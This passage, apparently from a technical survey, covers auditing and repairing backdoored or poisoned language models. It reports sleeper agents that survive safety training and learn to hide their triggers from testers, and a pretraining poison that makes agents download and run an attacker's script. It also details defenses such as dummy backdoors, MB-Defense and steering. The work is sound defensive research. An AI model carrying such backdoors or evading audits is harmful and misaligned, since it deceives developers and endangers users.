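The first three steps come before training because they take few resources and the developer can still delete any problem data. A clean result in the first step is no reason to skip the next two. The filters are mainly useful for choosing what to read. Yan and colleagues' quality filter did no better than chance on praise for Joe Biden, and filters normally flag a few scattered examples even in clean data.

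The third step should produce a list of suspicions as well as deletions. The suspicions might include a company whose reviews are all hostile, a system prompt that recurs for no clear reason, or a task whose answers keep mentioning the same country. A person and a strong language model should both read the samples, because the model may be better at predicting what the data will teach and the person knows what the developer wanted.

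The developer should train a test copy that users can't access. If a batch of data looked suspicious, the developer can also train a version without it, and should repeat the training several times for each version.

Comparing the model with its base model may reveal tasks or words that nobody noticed in the data. The task audit by Sun and colleagues named the right task for about half of the poisoned models. It takes about 2.7 GPU-hours for the first model and much less for each further one from the same base. For fixed strings, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to read candidate triggers from the weight changes. This method often ranks part of the real trigger first among tens of thousands of tokens. Someone who controls the training can defeat it, but someone who only contributes examples lacks that control. All these results are leads for the sixth step.

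The sixth step gives the strongest evidence, as long as it includes controls. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who already knew the politician and the condition saw apparently loyal behavior in 40% of their conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% with the same model before training. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken ordinary compliance for a planted loyalty. Comparing politicians was more informative. In a separate test of a larger trained model, the loyal behavior appeared 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

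The auditor also has to ask enough questions. Suppose that both models criticize a senator in about 10% of their answers and each answers 200 questions. The difference between their rates then has a standard error of

√( 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200 ) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A gap of six points would arise by chance in about one comparison in 20, so an auditor who tested 100 subjects should expect about five such gaps. Requiring a gap of about ten points would reduce the chance of any false alarm among the 100 to about 5%. A slant smaller than that could still be real, so the auditor should repeat the test on borderline subjects with new questions.

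The final record should list the subjects, languages, system prompts and trigger types that the auditor tested, with the number of questions for each. An assistant meant for Spanish-speaking patients shouldn't be released if the auditor tested it only in English. If 200 questions about a company produced no hostile answers, the true rate on similar questions is probably below 1.5%. The record should also state any assumption that the base model was clean, and include a hash of the audited weights so that users can detect whether anyone replaced them before release. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat audits as evidence rather than guarantees, and this record lets them judge how much evidence they have.

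## Does further training remove a hidden behavior that the audit missed?

Developers often keep training a model after the stage that an auditor examined, but they have little reason to expect even a large amount of clean data to erase a hidden behavior that the audit missed. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, no example there contradicts the behavior, so it weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

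### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors, or hidden behaviors, such as writing code with security holes, and then tested whether standard safety training removed them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a model toward answers that people prefer), and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for requests that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them.

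In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Suppose a backdoor responds to its exact trigger and, less often, to similar strings. Testers who find some of those similar strings will train the model to behave well on them. The exact trigger still works, but the model now passes more of the testers' checks.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is inconclusive, according to Souly and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they hadn't planted the backdoors during pretraining. Another study did, and a backdoor that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning and preference training. However, that study's models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

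### When clean training does weaken a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly an implanted behavior fades with further training. They resumed pretraining a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches.

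Souly and colleagues tried only three mixtures. In one, the backdoor's success rate dropped faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. All three started near 100%, so a developer can't use the initial success rate to estimate how much clean training is enough. The clean phase was also short compared with the 71,000 batches the model had already processed, and Souly and colleagues think longer clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

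The effect of further training depends largely on whether the clean data contradicts the hidden rule. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned 20% of Alpaca to make Llama-2-7B answer rudely after a trigger, and then fine-tuned the model on 128 clean pairs. This made little difference for three of the four triggers. The success rate fell only from 83.5% to 80.3% for one of these, the rare token "cf", but from 83.5% to 1.8% for the fourth trigger.

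That fourth trigger was a style of phrasing that GPT-4o produced by rewriting the requests, and it was probably not very distinctive. When Kim and Lee used the same style to make the model refuse requests, the model answered only 16.5% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 57.8% for a clean model, apparently because it refused many of those too. If so, the 128 clean pairs included requests in much the same style with normal answers, which directly contradict the rule.

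The same reasoning suggests that later training could weaken a standing instruction about a common subject. Yan and colleagues found in their dilution test that clean answers about Joe Biden reduced the slant, but they mixed those answers into the poisoned dataset instead of training on them afterward.

### A backdoor that survived the training of an agent

In October 2026, researchers from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions published the most complete test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was either a rare string or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request.

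The researchers then trained the models to be command-line agents, using only clean data. They fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples, trained them on 9,369 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model produced the harmful command after each stage, averaged over three training runs.

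| Stage just completed | Path: at least once in 32 attempts | Path: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figure people are most likely to quote, 92.7%, counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. The higher figure matters for an attacker whose trigger comes up many times and who needs only one success, but an auditor who asks each question once would see a rate closer to the lower one.

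The two measures also show that the risk was uneven. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have come mostly from a small share of the prompts. An auditor who knew the trigger but tried it on only a few requests could easily have missed the behavior.

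Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more visible than after pretraining. The pretrained model had not learned the chat format the researchers used to test it. Fine-tuning taught it to respond in that format with commands, and the harmful command then appeared along with the useful ones. The two later stages changed little.

Larger models were more vulnerable. After all the training, the path trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Chance also had a large effect, since the three runs of the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Ordinary tests did not reveal the hidden behavior at any size, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

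These results apply only partly to instruction-tuning data. The successful poison consisted of ordinary documents that stated the rule as a fact. When the researchers instead used sample conversations demonstrating the behavior, which are closer to what an instruction dataset contains, the path trigger reached only 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned response pattern but not a learned belief. They planted only one fixed command and leave open whether a behavior without fixed wording, such as a slant against a politician, would last as long.

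### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

If ordinary training can't be relied on to remove a hidden behavior, a developer can try training designed to remove it. Two methods from 2026 don't require the developer to know the attacker's trigger. In both, the developer plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too.

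Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different backdoors have anything in common inside a model. For a trigger t, they calculated the average change that it causes in a layer's activity h:

TAC(t) = average of ( h(x with t) − h(x) )

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers that both made a model comply with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, pairs of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may arise because the model was about to give similar answers.

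In the main tests, 200 poisoned examples had taught each model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The researchers planted their own trigger, "BadMagic", with 200 more examples, then used another 200 to train the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. The table compares this method with plain refusal training on a finished Llama-3.1-8B model. GPT-4o rated the quality of ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

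| Unknown trigger | Attack success before | After plain refusal training | After the dummy method | Quality before and after the dummy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% | 5.3 and 5.4 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% | 5.2 and 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% | 5.0 and 5.2 |

The comparison with refusal training shows that the dummy method did more than make the model refuse more readily. Quality scores matter too, since a model that no longer works properly also has a low attack success rate. BEEAR, an older method, reduced attack success with the random string to 8.1%, but quality fell from 5.3 to 1.6. The dummy method also lowered quality on Mistral-7B, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

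The method's main weakness is that the developer has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. Iwahana and colleagues also tested backdoors that made a model begin its answers with an insult, and a dummy with the same effect removed them almost completely. But a dummy that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. A developer without a specific suspicion would have to plant dummies for many behaviors, which takes more computation and could reduce the model's quality.

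Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, doesn't require a guess about the aim, but the developer has to use it during instruction tuning. The developer replaces 4% of the dataset with examples that pair four short triggers with strings of random words. After the model has learned these along with any hidden poison, a second round of training uses 128 clean pairs. For a request x with a normal answer y, and the same request x′ with one of the developer's triggers and its nonsense answer y′, the loss is

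L = −log p(y | x) − λ · log σ( p(y | x′) / p(y′ | x′) )

The first term preserves the model's ability to answer normally. In the second, the function σ rises toward 1 as the ratio grows, so the loss falls when the normal answer becomes more likely than the nonsense despite the trigger. The weight λ was 0.1.

Before the second round, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's nonsense, and the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior. The model had partly merged the rules, which would explain why removing one also affected the other. The table compares Llama-2-7B models that learned to be rude, with and without the defense.

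| Attacker's trigger | Attack success without and with MB-Defense | Ordinary requests answered correctly without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| The token "cf" | 83.5% and 0.9% | 54.6% and 54.6% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% and 0.0% | 56.9% and 53.2% |
| An inserted sentence about a film | 96.3% and 0.5% | 50.9% and 54.1% |
| GPT-4o's phrasing | 83.5% and 0.0% | 42.2% and 51.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, the defended models answered 76.6% to 81.2% of ordinary requests correctly, a few points less than the undefended poisoned models. A model trained on clean data answered 90.4% correctly. The attacks also used far more poisoned data than the Alpaca experiments with standing instructions.

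The number of planted triggers was critical. On Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers kept attack success at 0.5% or less. With six, it was between 38.5% and 97.2%, and with only one, the attack based on sentence structure still worked 99.1% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything odd. They could find the best number because they had planted the attacks themselves, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't find it this way.

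*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes three more repair methods. The first searches the small set of weights added during fine-tuning for the directions through which a backdoor acts, and removes those directions without retraining. It reduced attack success from almost 100% to less than 10%. The second adds several blocks to the model before training, steers the harmful behavior into one of them, and switches that block off. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The third resembles the dummy method: the developer plants different backdoors in copies of the model, suppresses the components that the backdoors share, and briefly retrains the model on ordinary tasks.

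### Switching a backdoor off while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights alone. It adds a chosen direction v to the model's internal activity h at each step, so that the model continues with

h + α·v

where α sets the strength of the push. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, reported trying this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download models that strangers have modified to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face advertise this change in their names, and since it alters the weights anyway, a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

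The direction came from the generic questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored behavior, and it worked no better than random directions. No single intervention turned off the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction that can be used to detect a behavior therefore doesn't necessarily control it. Antoun and colleagues found the same with features that recognized a trigger. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have less need for it.

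The experiment also showed that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sound paragraph, so developers should check longer answers after any repair.

### Why nobody can measure a repair on an unknown trigger

To measure an attack success rate, a developer has to know the trigger and write requests that contain it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can test only ordinary requests, and a backdoored model answers those normally both before and after the repair. The test results could therefore be the same whether or not the repair worked.

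The developer can check that the planted dummy backdoor no longer works, but this is weak evidence that the unknown backdoor is gone. Searching for the real trigger may not help either. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

Even if the behavior appears less often after further training, it may only be harder to trigger, as with the sleeper agents that had learned to recognize their triggers better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a similar problem with unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning is a different task from removing a backdoor, but developers judge both by whether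 an unwanted output stops appearing.

A slant on a known topic is easier to check. A developer who suspects a slant against a particular company can ask the model the same 200 questions before and after a repair and compare the answers.

For agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking actions before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This can stop a harmful command whatever triggered it, but it would not prevent a slightly unfair answer.

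A developer can also estimate how well a repair works in general by testing it on copies of the model with various planted backdoors that were not used to design the repair. If it removed all of 20 such backdoors, the true failure rate on backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The estimate would be weak evidence of how well the repair works on an attacker's backdoor with a different kind of trigger or aim.
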